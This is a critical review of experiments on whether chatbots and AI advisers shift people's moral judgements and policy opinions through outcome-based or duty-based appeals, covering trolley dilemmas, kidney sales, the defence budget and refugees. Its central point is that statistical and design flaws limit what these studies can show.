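People seldom reframe an argument to fit their audience's values unless prompted. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) notes that this holds even when they could win a cash prize for being persuasive. In two earlier studies, fewer than 10% of those asked to persuade political opponents appealed to the opponents' values. But many people will choose a reframed message if it is already written for them. When Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla offered 249 American liberals two ready-made environmental messages for a conservative audience, 73% picked the one written in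 conservative terms. Those who didn't pick it tended to want to stay true to their own values.

To match an appeal to a listener's values, a chatbot needs only an instruction and some information about the listener. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, gave GPT-4o each participant's answers to a questionnaire on the five concerns and told it to fit its case for transgender rights to those answers. Participants' support rose compared with that of people who had no conversation. But the study didn't test a chatbot that ignored participants' values, so it can't separate the effect of matching from the effect of talking to a persuasive chatbot. The wider evidence on reframing is mixed. Most of the experiments that Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla cite found that it helped, but several did not, and it did poorly in the levers study.

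### Hard cases

The duty message in the UNICEF experiment was that "it is everyone's duty to help the ones in need". If everyone knew that the money would help nobody, this duty would give no reason to send it, so by the test the message looks outcome-based. It still differs from the outcome message, which was that donating helps those in need and also "maximizes the total welfare", because the duty depends on doing some good but not on doing the most good overall. If a donation helped a hungry child but reduced the donor's well-being by more than the child gained, the argument from total welfare would fail, but the duty to help might still hold.

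Much moral argument about charity appeals to a duty that depends on an outcome. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes, and that by the same reasoning people ought to help distant strangers. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* tested this argument against a photograph of a single child in need. This is a reasonable way to compare argument with emotion, but it would be a poor way to compare duty with outcomes, because Singer's "ought" depends on the child being saved.

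"What if everyone did that?" can be an outcome-based or a duty-based appeal. Bos and colleagues put a version of it in their duty message, which stressed acting in a way that could serve as a blueprint for others. A reader might take this as a prediction that if they ignore the rules, other people will copy them and the virus will spread. That reason is outcome-based and depends on other people seeing what the reader does. Or a reader might take it as Immanuel Kant meant it, as a duty not to act on any principle that one couldn't want everybody to follow, even if nobody will see or copy the behaviour. Rule utilitarianism sounds similar because it tells people to follow whichever rules would do the most good if everyone followed them, but it justifies those rules by their results. A message of one or two sentences usually won't show which of these its readers have in mind.

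The rights argument for legal kidney sales is duty-based, although it puts no duty on the person who might sell. If people have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies, everyone else has a duty not to stop them, even if legal sales would not shorten the waiting list at all. But the typical duty-based and utilitarian replies that Sheen prints both contain both reasons, in a different order. The duty-based reply starts with personal liberty and moves on to less suffering and "more lives saved", while the utilitarian reply starts with lives saved and moves on to the seller's "autonomy to make decisions about their own bodies".

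A practical way to check a mixed message like that is to delete each reason in turn. In "join the register, because your organs could save lives and because you would accept one yourself", either reason supports the request on its own, so the message makes two separate appeals. Sometimes one reason depends on the other. In a televised address in March 2020, which Bos and colleagues quote, the German chancellor Angela Merkel called keeping a distance a "remedy" and asked people to do it "out of respect for one another". Respect sounds like a duty, but here it depends on the outcome, because keeping a distance would hardly show respect if it did nothing to slow the virus.

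### Moral words and moral reasons

Software can't reliably identify a message's moral framing from its vocabulary. In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, Carrasco-Farré (2024) used an extended dictionary of words linked to the five moral foundations to count moral words in arguments from an Anthropic experiment. In that experiment, people and the model Claude 3 Opus had argued for claims such as allowing the sale of lab-grown meat. Claude's arguments averaged 12.09 on this measure and the human ones 9.91, though the two were about equally persuasive. The gap appeared under all four of Claude's prompts, including one that asked for logical reasoning and one that let it invent facts.

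Every word count in the paper is a multiple of three, which suggests that each argument entered the data three times, perhaps once for each person who read it. If so, the paper overstates its precision, and the interval around the difference of 2.18 should run from about 0.9 to 3.5 instead of 1.4 to 2.9. The wider interval still excludes zero, so Claude probably did use more moral words.

This doesn't show that Claude gave more moral reasons, or reasons of a particular kind. "Suffering" appeared 111 times in its arguments and 9 times in the human ones, while the use of "duty" did not differ significantly. These counts don't establish that Claude preferred to argue from outcomes, because either word can appear in either kind of argument. "Nobody has the right to cause such suffering" is a duty-based argument, and "our duty is to do the most good" is an outcome-based one. "You gave your word"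 states an obligation without using any obviously moral term. The egoist message in the UNICEF experiment used "responsibility" to tell people to keep their money.

Recent studies still use this shortcut. *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (2025) measured the moral appeal of AI-written messages by the share of their words that appeared in a moral dictionary. In a study of group discussions with AI teammates, *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) found no moral words in 71% of messages and inferred that only a minority had any moral framing. Such counts are a fair measure of moral tone, but to identify which reason an argument rests on, a person or a model has to read it and apply something like the test above.

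### Comparing the two kinds fairly

If the outcome version of the donor message gets more sign-ups than the duty version, the moral reason may not be the cause, because the two messages will usually differ in other ways too.

The most obvious other difference between outcome-based and duty-based appeals is the amount of information they contain. Outcome-based appeals tend to include facts and figures about patients, waiting lists and survival, while an argument from fairness can be made in one sentence. If extra facts make a message more persuasive, as the levers study suggested, an outcome-based chatbot could be more persuasive only because it gives more information. The appeals can also differ in emotion, since a description of a dying patient is more moving than a principle.

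Careful wording reduces these differences but does not remove them. The UNICEF messages share an opening and a structure, but the outcome version has 39 words and the duty version 30, and only the outcome version contains the rather technical phrase "sum of everyone's payoff". Bos and colleagues let their two statements differ by more than a word so that each would convey the broader spirit of its school of ethics. This makes the appeals more natural, but also makes it harder to know which part of a statement had the effect.

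A study may also find no difference because its arguments were too similar. Sheen capped every reply at 100 words, which kept the styles similar in length, and found no clear difference between utilitarian and deontological arguments. But if the typical replies are representative, both groups heard about lives saved as well as personal freedom. Afterwards, participants rated whether the chatbot had argued about the good of society or of the individual, used emotion or told a story. None of these ratings covered duties or rights, so they can't show whether people noticed the intended contrast.

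Researchers can use machine learning to compare the core arguments of texts across conditions, as they did in the experiments on immigration and teachers' political views, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). This check is harder when a study compares moral reasons. Telling both groups how many lives a donor can save also gives the duty group the outcome reason, but telling neither group makes the outcome appeal much weaker.

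## How outcome-based and duty-based AI advice changes moral judgements

Most research on this question uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody acts. In the "switch" version, pulling a lever diverts the trolley onto another track, where it kills one person. In the "footbridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Outcome-based reasoning favours acting in both versions, while a duty never to kill forbids it. People are more willing to pull the lever than to push the stranger.

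These cases are artificial, but outcome-based and duty-based reasons support different choices in them, so researchers can see which way advice has moved someone. But the answers are harder to interpret than they seem.

### Measuring the two inclinations separately

Someone who says it is right to push the stranger may care a great deal about saving the five people, or may have little objection to killing. A single yes-or-no answer can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Relying on it puts concern for outcomes and concern for duty at opposite ends of one scale, although a person can feel both strongly, or neither.

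Process dissociation, which the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, separately estimates people's inclinations to judge by outcomes and by duty. It uses one set of dilemmas in which the harm serves the greater good, as in the footbridge dilemma, and another in which a similar harm achieves too little, for instance pushing the stranger to save five people from bruises. In the second set, outcomes and duty both count against the harm.

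The method assumes that people answer in one of three ways. With probability U they go by outcomes, so they reject the pointless harm and accept the useful one. When they don't go by outcomes, they go by duty with probability D and reject both. If neither guides them, they accept both. It follows that:

P(reject harm when it does not serve the greater good) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm when it does) = (1 − U) × D

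Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, and dividing the second line by (1 − U) gives D:

U = P(reject harm when it does not serve the greater good) − P(reject harm when it does)

D = P(reject harm when it does) ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose one person rejects 85% of the harms that don't serve the greater good and 55% of those that do. Then U = 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30, and D = 0.55 ÷ 0.70 = 0.79. A second person rejects 40% and 10%, respectively. Their U is also 0.30, but their D is 0.10 ÷ 0.70 = 0.14. The second person accepts 90% of the harms that serve the greater good, compared with 45% for the first, and on a simple count would look far more devoted to the greater good. By this method, the two care equally about outcomes (U) and differ only in how strongly duty leads them to reject harm (D).

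D cannot be calculated for anyone who always judges by outcomes, because 1 − U is then zero, so researchers have to exclude these people. A more serious weakness is that the duty-based answer is always "no", so someone who is reluctant to approve of any drastic act will get a high D, whether or not duty is the reason.

### Discussing twenty dilemmas with a chatbot

Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation to test two chatbots built on GPT-4o, one with duty-based principles and one with outcome-based principles. Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone, ten from each set. A week later, each participant was randomly assigned to one of the chatbots and discussed each dilemma with it before judging the dilemma again. Two weeks after that, participants judged the same dilemmas alone again.

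Of the 160 people who joined, 34 missed at least one of the three waves, and the researchers excluded two others. The remaining 124 averaged about 49 exchanges with their chatbot, or two to three per dilemma. The scores below are standardized, so zero is the average across the whole experiment and one unit is about one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Inclination measured | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
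|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty-based | Outcomes | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Duty | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The changes in the other inclination were small enough to be due to chance.

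Two weeks later, about 72% of the shift produced by duty-based advice and 81% of the shift produced by outcome-based advice remained. Lyu and colleagues conclude that only the duty shift partly faded, because only its decline was statistically significant. But the duty shift declined by 0.23 and the outcome shift by 0.16, in groups of about 60 people each, which is weak evidence that duty-based persuasion wears off faster.

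### Whether people internalized the principles

Lyu and colleagues write that the lasting shifts suggest "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement". People who internalize a principle adopt it as their own, so they should also apply it to new cases. No chatbot was present in the last wave, so people had no conversation partner to please, which is some evidence for internalization.

However, the last wave used the same 20 dilemmas, so someone who had argued through each one with a chatbot could repeat a remembered answer without having adopted any general principle. Stories about killing one person to save others are fairly memorable, though the researchers consider two weeks long enough to limit the effect of memory, citing earlier persuasion studies that used similar intervals. New dilemmas in the last wave would have been a much better test of whether people had adopted a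 principle.

The experiment also had no neutral assistant that helped people think through each dilemma without taking a side. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, and the two groups moved in different directions, so the content of the advice must have mattered. But the design can't show how either group would have compared with people who discussed the dilemmas just as thoroughly with an impartial partner.

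### From dilemmas to policies

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who used the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on outcomes and about the same on duty. Those who used the duty-based chatbot scored 0.77 higher on duty but 0.75 lower on outcomes, so its effect was less selective than in the first experiment.

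Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with 11 proposed policies and how likely they would be to vote for them. The chatbots had not discussed any of these policies, which included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists.

Lyu and colleagues estimated that the duty-based chatbot, by strengthening people's duty inclination, lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. Agreement fell by an estimated 0.52 points for abortion rights, 0.44 for compulsory vaccination and 0.22 for enforced quarantine. They found no such effect of the outcome-based chatbot on any policy. They had predicted this difference, reasoning that people who care about outcomes still disagree about what a policy will do, while people who care about duty avoid taking part in a possible wrong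 and so prefer to leave things as they are.

These estimates come from a mediation analysis, which multiplies the chatbot's effect on duty inclination by how strongly duty inclination is associated with opinion on the policy. For example, if the chatbot raises the duty inclination score by 0.6, and people who score one unit higher rate a policy 0.7 points lower, the indirect effect is 0.6 × −0.7 = −0.42.

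Only the first number comes from random assignment. The second is a correlation that could have other causes. For example, religious people might score higher on duty and also oppose abortion. The analysis would then show an indirect effect on opinions about abortion even if the chatbot had changed none of them. Comparing the groups' average policy ratings would be a more direct test, but the main results include only the indirect effects.

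Another problem is that the duty-based answer to a dilemma is always "no". The researchers described every policy as new, so supporting one always meant saying yes to a change. The duty-based chatbot may simply have made people more willing to reject proposals. That would explain why the estimates are negative for gun restrictions as well as torture, and for abortion rights as well as the death penalty. Presenting some policies as existing laws that the government might repeal would help separate a sense of duty from a general preference for "no".

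### Short advice from AI and human advisers

In the doctoral dissertation *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) tested the effect of a few sentences of advice, which is closer to ordinary use than discussing 20 dilemmas with a chatbot in one sitting. The first of its four experiments had 1,168 German-speaking participants, mostly students. Some received advice labelled as ChatGPT's, some received advice labelled as a human moral expert's, and others received none. ChatGPT wrote all of the advice, and the wording was the same under both labels. For each dilemma, the advice was randomly assigned to be duty-based or outcome-based.

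Without advice, a typical participant had about a 42% chance of choosing the duty-based option in a typical dilemma. Duty-based advice labelled as coming from an AI raised that chance to about 56%, an odds ratio of 1.75. The same advice labelled as coming from a human had a similar effect, with an odds ratio of 1.78. Outcome-based advice had almost no effect, with odds ratios of 0.98 for the AI label and 1.09 for the human label.

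Most people would have chosen the outcome-based option without advice, as the no-advice group showed. Duty-based advice therefore had a larger effect on people's choices, even though they matched both kinds of advice about equally often. Without the no-advice group for comparison, the two kinds of advice would have looked equally persuasive.

The result is uncertain, partly because two of the eight dilemmas in the analysis were deliberately non-moral. One was about whether to take a train or a bus, which has no obvious duty-based option. The baseline figures are also odd. In the donation, sacrifice and lifeboat dilemmas, 22%, 61% and 26% of people without advice chose what Wolff counts as the duty-based option. But in the research from which Wolff adapted these dilemmas, 24%, 71% and 22% chose the *outcome-based* option. Wolff reworded some dilemmas, which may explain this, or the analysis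 may have reversed some of the labels. If it did, the overall estimates mix opposite effects.

The second experiment, with 754 people, compared altruistic with selfish advice on everyday conflicts between helping others and suiting oneself. Both kinds of advice changed people's choices. Selfish advice labelled as AI raised the odds of a selfish choice by 65%, and altruistic advice with the same label lowered them by 25%. Wolff concludes that altruistic advice was more influential because people's choices matched it more often. But people already leaned towards altruism without advice, and selfish AI advice changed choices more relative to that baseline.

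In the third experiment, 361 people saw advice from both an AI and a human adviser on each of four dilemmas. In the sacrificial dilemmas, the odds of an outcome-based choice were 8.4 times as high when both advisers argued from outcomes as when both argued from duty. The interval runs from 2.1 to 33.8, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Because everyone received advice, the experiment can't show whether outcome-based advice raised the odds, duty-based advice lowered them, or both. When the advisers disagreed, people sided with the AI about as often as with the human.

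In the fourth experiment, people made a decision before they read any advice. Opposing advice led many of them to change their minds, especially those who had first made an outcome-based choice in a sacrificial dilemma. This fits the first experiment, in which duty-based advice was more effective. AI and human advice again had similar effects.

### Advice with and without reasons

The chatbots and advisers described so far all gave a recommendation together with a moral reason, so either could have changed people's answers. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, separated the two. In May 2023 they showed Americans the footbridge dilemma with advice for or against pushing the stranger. The advice came from answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022, when the model would still take either side. Some people read the full answer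 with its argument, while others read only the sentence with the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser.

The table shows how many of the 1,269 people in the analysis thought it right to push.

| Adviser and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without one | 77% | 23% |
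| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without one | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, and neither the argument nor the adviser's identity mattered much. The analysis included only people who could afterwards say who had advised them and what the advice was. This probably overstates the effect among everyone who read the advice, because it leaves out those who paid the least attention.

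Participants rated the advice as more plausible when it included an argument, but they followed it no more often. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a moral dilemma is an unpleasant choice between two bad options, that any recommendation offers a way out, and that people justify their decision to themselves afterwards. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than those who followed identical advice from the moral adviser, perhaps because they couldn't appeal to a chatbot's moral authority. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

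The result makes it hard to tell whether appeals to outcomes or to duty are more persuasive. In a sacrificial dilemma, the outcome-based adviser recommends the sacrifice and the duty-based adviser opposes it, so the moral framing and the position change together. If a bare recommendation works as well as a reasoned one, the framing may have very little effect. To isolate the effect of framing, researchers would need advisers who reach the same conclusion for different reasons. For example, one could oppose pushing a person off a bridge to save others because killing is wrong, and another because people would stop trusting strangers.

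Lyu and colleagues' experiments partly avoid this problem. In the ten dilemmas where the harm serves no greater good, both kinds of principle lead to the same recommendation. But in the other ten they lead to opposite recommendations, and the scores combine answers from both sets.

### Why the studies disagree about outcome-based advice

Lyu and colleagues' outcome-based chatbot changed people's inclinations about as much as their duty-based chatbot did, but outcome-based advice had almost no effect in Wolff's first experiment.

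One difference is that Lyu and colleagues' participants had a conversation with a chatbot, which could answer the objections that a sceptic about sacrificing one person for five probably has. They also heard the same kind of reasoning applied to 20 cases in a row, while each of Wolff's participants received a mixture of outcome-based and duty-based advice. These differences may well have made outcome-based persuasion stronger, but a conversation isn't necessary. In the footbridge experiment, a single sentence was enough to produce a large majority in favour of pushing.

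Starting opinions could partly explain why that sentence worked. Krügel and colleagues had no group without advice, but they cite earlier research in which most people judged that the stranger should not be pushed. Advice to push could therefore change many minds. In Wolff's dilemmas, a typical participant already leaned slightly towards the outcome-based option, so outcome-based advice could change fewer. But about 42% of choices in those dilemmas were duty-based without any advice, and outcome-based advice hardly reduced that share, so starting opinions can't be the full explanation.

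The studies also measured different things, since Wolff counted choices and Lyu and colleagues calculated inclinations. But Lyu and colleagues' outcome-based chatbot almost certainly changed people's choices too, because it raised U and left D roughly unchanged. People reject useful sacrifices with probability (1 − U) × D, so if U rises while D stays the same, they must be accepting more of them. In the earlier example, raising U from 0.30 to 0.50 with D still at 0.79 would cut the share of useful sacrifices rejected from 55% to about 39%. In principle, U could rise just because people reject more of the pointless harms, which would not show up in a count of sacrifices, but then D would have to rise too.

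Wolff proposes another explanation, that giving reasons for a sacrifice provokes resistance by drawing attention to the person who will die. Krügel and colleagues' data offer little support for this. Advice to push was slightly less effective with an argument than without one, but the difference could be due to chance, and a large majority of participants who received the argument still favoured pushing.

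The most plausible explanations are the length of the conversation, people's starting opinions and the problems in Wolff's set of dilemmas. An experiment could settle much of this by giving three groups the same dilemmas, one with a conversation, one with a few sentences of advice and one with neither. For now, the main evidence that only duty-based advice works is one experiment, and the footbridge results count against that claim.

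### Distrust of outcome-based advisers

People say they distrust AI advisers, and often that they distrust outcome-based advisers too. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first two, participants judged a dilemma, read a recommendation from an AI or human adviser, and rated how much they trusted the adviser.

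People trusted AI advisers less than human advisers, even when the advice was identical. They were also less willing to rely on the AI advisers for other issues, and would blame someone more for following them. Even when people agreed with an AI's advice, they expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human who had said the same.

Trust in outcome-based advisers depended on whether the victim's death was the means of saving others or a side effect. When it was the means, as in smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a hidden group, people trusted advisers who opposed the sacrifice more than those who favoured it. When it was a side effect, as in diverting poisonous gas towards one hospital patient, people had more trust in the advisers who favoured the sacrifice. This was partly because people trust advisers they agree with, and 70% favoured the sacrifice in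 the side-effect cases, compared with 42% in the others. Once Myers and Everett accounted for agreement, people trusted the outcome-based advisers less in both kinds of case.

The second experiment added dilemmas in which nobody would be killed. In one, a man could either give money to an effective malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for his son's classmate. People again trusted the outcome-based adviser less, but in these dilemmas the gap disappeared after accounting for whether they agreed with the adviser. The gap remained in dilemmas about killing, where it was larger for human advisers than for AI ones.

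This last difference may reflect what people expect of a machine, as they were more surprised when an AI gave duty-based advice than outcome-based advice. In another of the experiments, 377 people compared four unlabelled advisers across three versions of a dilemma. They most trusted the adviser that always opposed the sacrifice, and 49% thought the one that always favoured the sacrifice was the most likely to be an AI.

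These findings do not show whether people resist the advice. In the first two experiments, Myers and Everett asked participants for their own judgements only before showing them the recommendation. In the comparison of unlabelled advisers, they asked only afterwards, and everyone had seen the same advice, so there was nothing to compare the answers with.

In studies that measured both attitudes and influence, distrust of AI did not reliably predict whether people followed its advice. Krügel and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT lower on moral authority than the moral adviser (2.28 compared with 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6), but followed it about as often. In Wolff's first experiment, people with a more favourable attitude to AI were no more likely to follow its advice. In the third, when the two advisers agreed about a sacrificial dilemma, people who were more accepting of AI followed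 the advice more often. When the advisers disagreed, people tended to side with the one they rated as more helpful, but they gave these ratings after deciding, so they may only have been justifying their choice.

The evidence on whether distrust weakens outcome-based advice is mixed. Such advice had a weak effect in Wolff's first experiment, as the distrust would predict, but advice to push the stranger had a strong effect. No experiment here measured people's trust in an adviser and then tested whether that adviser could change their answer to a new dilemma.

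Distrust may matter more when people decide whether to ask an AI. In each of these experiments, the researchers showed participants the advice. Outside a study, someone who distrusts chatbots on moral questions can avoid asking them, but may still come across moral advice in an answer about something else.

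## How moral framing by AI changes opinions on policies

Researchers can separate moral reasons from recommendations more easily in policy debates than in sacrificial dilemmas. They can have a chatbot argue for the same law, such as one allowing kidney sales, by appealing to either outcomes or duty, and then compare the effects.

Very few experiments have tested how moral framing by AI changes opinions on policies. Lyu and colleagues had people rate policies, but their chatbots never discussed those policies. Most other studies of AI and policy opinions compare facts with stories, or tailored messages with generic ones. The most direct test is the experiment on kidney sales in Sheen's 2025 thesis.

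### Four ways to argue for kidney sales

Sheen chose the topic of a legal market in kidneys partly because experts and the public disagree about it. In the surveys the thesis cites, around 80% of economists supported such a market, compared with 44% of the public.

The experiment had 632 American participants from MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They rated the idea from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). Those in the four chatbot groups then stated their view, read an argument from GPT-3.5 and had three chances to reply, which took about four minutes. The control group spent the same time writing a paragraph about their own view, because thinking about the subject might itself change people's minds. Everyone rated the idea again straight afterwards, and Sheen asked them to rate it again after one, seven and 18 weeks.

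All four chatbots raised support at first. The outcome-based one raised it by an average of 0.65 points and the duty-based one by 0.45, while the control group hardly changed. The table shows each group's standardized change from its starting point, with an asterisk marking changes that could easily be due to chance.

| Argument | Straight after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
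| Outcome-based | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19* | 0.25* |
| Duty-based | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14* | 0.08* |
| Emotional | 0.23 | 0.17* | 0.18* | 0.07* |
| Narrative | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24* |

These figures look larger than they would in most persuasion studies because Sheen divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, about 1.5 points. Opinions themselves varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 among people who stayed to the end. Dividing by 2.7 instead gives immediate effects of about 0.24 for outcomes and 0.17 for duty.

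### Whether outcomes beat duty

Sheen had predicted that the duty-based chatbot would do better, but the outcome-based one came out ahead by 0.20 points. This gap could easily be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would appear in about 23% of such experiments even if the two framings worked equally well (p = 0.23). The group sizes and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.57, so the outcome-based framing may have been better by more than half a point, or the duty-based framing may have been slightly better.

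With about 130 people in one group and 122 in the other, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference. A standard approximation is:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here s is the standard deviation of the changes, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold. For this experiment:

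2.8 × 1.47 × √(1/130 + 1/122) ≈ 0.52 points

The two chatbots moved people by only 0.55 points on average. The study would have had a good chance of showing a difference between them only if one had been almost three times as effective as the other, for example 0.81 points compared with 0.29. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.20 points would take about 850 people in each group.

The gap may also have been narrower because the duty-based chatbot's typical replies mentioned saving lives too. The outcome-based chatbot could have made a stronger case by using figures, which its typical replies lacked. Sheen, for example, cites an estimate that paying donors would save 5,000 to 10,000 American lives a year.

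The safest conclusion is that both framings can change opinions on a policy, but neither has been proven more persuasive. Given this result, the duty framing is unlikely to have a large advantage, at least for this model and topic.

### Comparing effects over time

At seven weeks, the narrative group's change was 0.22 (p = 0.045) and the outcome-based group's was 0.19 (p = 0.08), with almost identical confidence intervals of about 0.01 to 0.43 and −0.02 to 0.40. The p-values fall just on either side of the 5% threshold. The thesis's conclusion that "only narrative arguments remained effective at seven weeks" makes the common statistical mistake of treating a difference in significance as evidence of a difference in effect.

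Testing each group against its own starting point can show whether that group changed, but researchers have to compare the groups directly to find out whether one changed more than another. Sheen also made this comparison across all five groups and found no sign that their changes differed at seven weeks (p = 0.77).

The same caution applies at 18 weeks, when the outcome-based effect appears to be three times as large as the duty-based one. By then only 60 people remained in the outcome-based group and 70 in the duty-based group, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

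It also applies to the claim that the chatbots had any effect after 18 weeks. Support across the four chatbot groups had risen from 3.95 to 4.27, a statistically significant change, while the control group's had barely changed. However, when Sheen compared the chatbot groups' change with the control group's, the difference was significant at one week (p = 0.014) but not at seven weeks (p = 0.20) or 18 weeks (p = 0.15). Some of the effect may have lasted for months, but the experiment shows only that it lasted a week.

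Dropout makes the later results harder to interpret. The number of participants fell from 632 to 499, 449 and then 350. By the end, about 54% of the outcome-based group had left, compared with 43% of the duty-based group and 39% of the controls. Sheen argues that dropout probably made the effects look smaller, because people who already agreed had less room to move. But it could also have made them look larger, if people who had gone back to their old opinion were more likely to drop out.

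A second experiment, with GPT-4o and 867 people, covered free trade as well as kidney sales. Its chatbots appealed to party loyalties, so it didn't compare arguments about outcomes with arguments about duty. Opinions on the two topics moved by similar amounts, although Sheen had expected opinions on free trade to be harder to change. Compared with the control group, the chatbots had a clear effect immediately after the conversations but not a week later (p = 0.10).

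People who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed their opinions slightly more after a week (a correlation of 0.12). How accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. People may be able to keep a new opinion after forgetting the reason for it, in which case the moral framing would matter less over time. But the persuasion could also explain the vividness, since people probably remember a conversation better if it changed their mind.

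### Chatbots arguing about the defence budget

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether framing alone can change opinions. Before and after talking with a chatbot, 336 Americans rated how US defence spending should change, from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase). One chatbot argued for cuts, another for an increase, and a third stayed neutral.

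The paper describes the frames as pacifist or fiscally conservative, but the prompts it prints told both persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism. One was to stress lower deficits, and the other was to defend essential spending and warn against excessive cuts. The position changed while the value stayed much the same, but a test of moral framing needs to change the value and keep the position the same. The study can show that chatbots changed opinions on the budget, but not that their moral framing was responsible.

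| Chatbot | Average change in rating | Difference from the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| For cuts | −0.44 | −0.19 (could be chance) |
| Neutral | −0.25 | – |
| For an increase | +0.18 | +0.43 |

The results contain another example of the mistake about significance. Compared with the neutral chatbot, only the pro-increase chatbot had a clear effect. The pro-cuts chatbot can look like the effective one because only the people who talked with it changed significantly from their own starting point, but people also lowered their ratings after talking with the neutral chatbot.

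Wise and colleagues conclude that chatbots persuade people whose values they match and can harden the views of people whose values they oppose. Some of the figures fit this conclusion. After talking with the pro-cuts chatbot, 35% of liberals lowered their rating, compared with 13% after talking with the neutral one. Among conservatives, the shares were 23% and 17%. The difference was largest among moderates, at 44% and 11%, but each group had fewer than 20 moderates.

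The evidence of hardening is much weaker. Of the 35 conservatives who talked with the pro-cuts chatbot, 12 raised their rating, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked with the neutral one. Wise and colleagues also count 32 of 62 liberals as hardening against the pro-increase chatbot, but their table shows that 32 is the number whose rating did not change. Only 7 of the 62 (11%) lowered their rating, compared with 9 of 68 (13%) after the neutral chatbot.

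The ratings may miss some hardening of views, because many liberals had already chosen the lowest value. Some participants argued back. After the pro-cuts chatbot suggested that military savings could help pay for border security, one conservative wanted more defence spending and an immediate halt to illegal immigration. The study also left out 178 of the 514 people recruited, including those who did not complete six exchanges. If people who disliked a chatbot's argument were more likely to quit, the study would understate how often persuasion backfires.

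### Climate change and refugees

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) compared a moral appeal with three other strategies for promoting action on climate change. The moral appeal invoked shared responsibility and social norms. Of the other strategies, one asked people to picture their future selves, one gave practical steps, and one let the model choose its own approach. Some participants read a fixed statement, while others chatted with a model for up to five rounds.

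Among the 1,129 Americans in the analysis, the moral appeal did no better than letting the model choose its strategy. Support for climate policies changed little under any strategy. It started at about 70 out of 100 and rose by an estimated 1.4 points after a chat without personalization. The moral appeal combined duty with social norms, and no other strategy appealed only to outcomes, so the result provides little evidence about which kind of moral reason works better.

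Doudkin and colleagues also gave the same messages to language models playing invented participants, whose support for climate policies rose by about 10 points in the same kind of chat. A campaign that chose its moral framing by testing messages on simulated people could badly overestimate the effect on real people.

Experiments on attitudes toward refugees suggest that a chatbot's approach can affect how much it changes people's opinions. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of conversation. One put participants in a first-person story, one encouraged empathy, one interviewed them about their own views, and one corrected misconceptions. In the UK, the story raised support for refugee policies by 5.7 points out of 100 compared with a neutral chat. Encouraging empathy added 2.5 points. Interviews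 and corrections each added about one point, which could be due to chance. In Kenya, stories, empathy and corrections each added about 6 points.

The advantage of the first-person story in the UK is therefore not a general rule. Its effect on policy support was also smaller when the comparison was a written leaflet instead of a neutral chat, and the 2.8-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In a third experiment, with a two-week follow-up, the effects were weaker again (p = 0.070). All four methods could use either outcome-based or duty-based reasons, so these results do not show which kind of reason is more persuasive.

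There seem to be no comparable experiments on vaccination or animal welfare, in which an AI argues for the same policy by appealing to outcomes with some people and to duty with others.

### Fitting the reason to the audience

An average effect could hide large differences between people. For example, outcome-based and duty-based arguments might look equally effective overall even if each persuaded only the people who already judge that way. In that case, matching the argument to the person would persuade many more people than using either one on everyone.

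Sheen tested a related idea by asking participants whether they made decisions rationally or intuitively. More rational decision-makers did not respond noticeably better to the outcome-based and duty-based arguments (a correlation of 0.10, which could be chance), and more intuitive ones did not respond better to emotion and stories (a correlation of −0.04). But a rational decision-maker may favour either outcomes or duty, and Sheen didn't measure which one each participant favoured.

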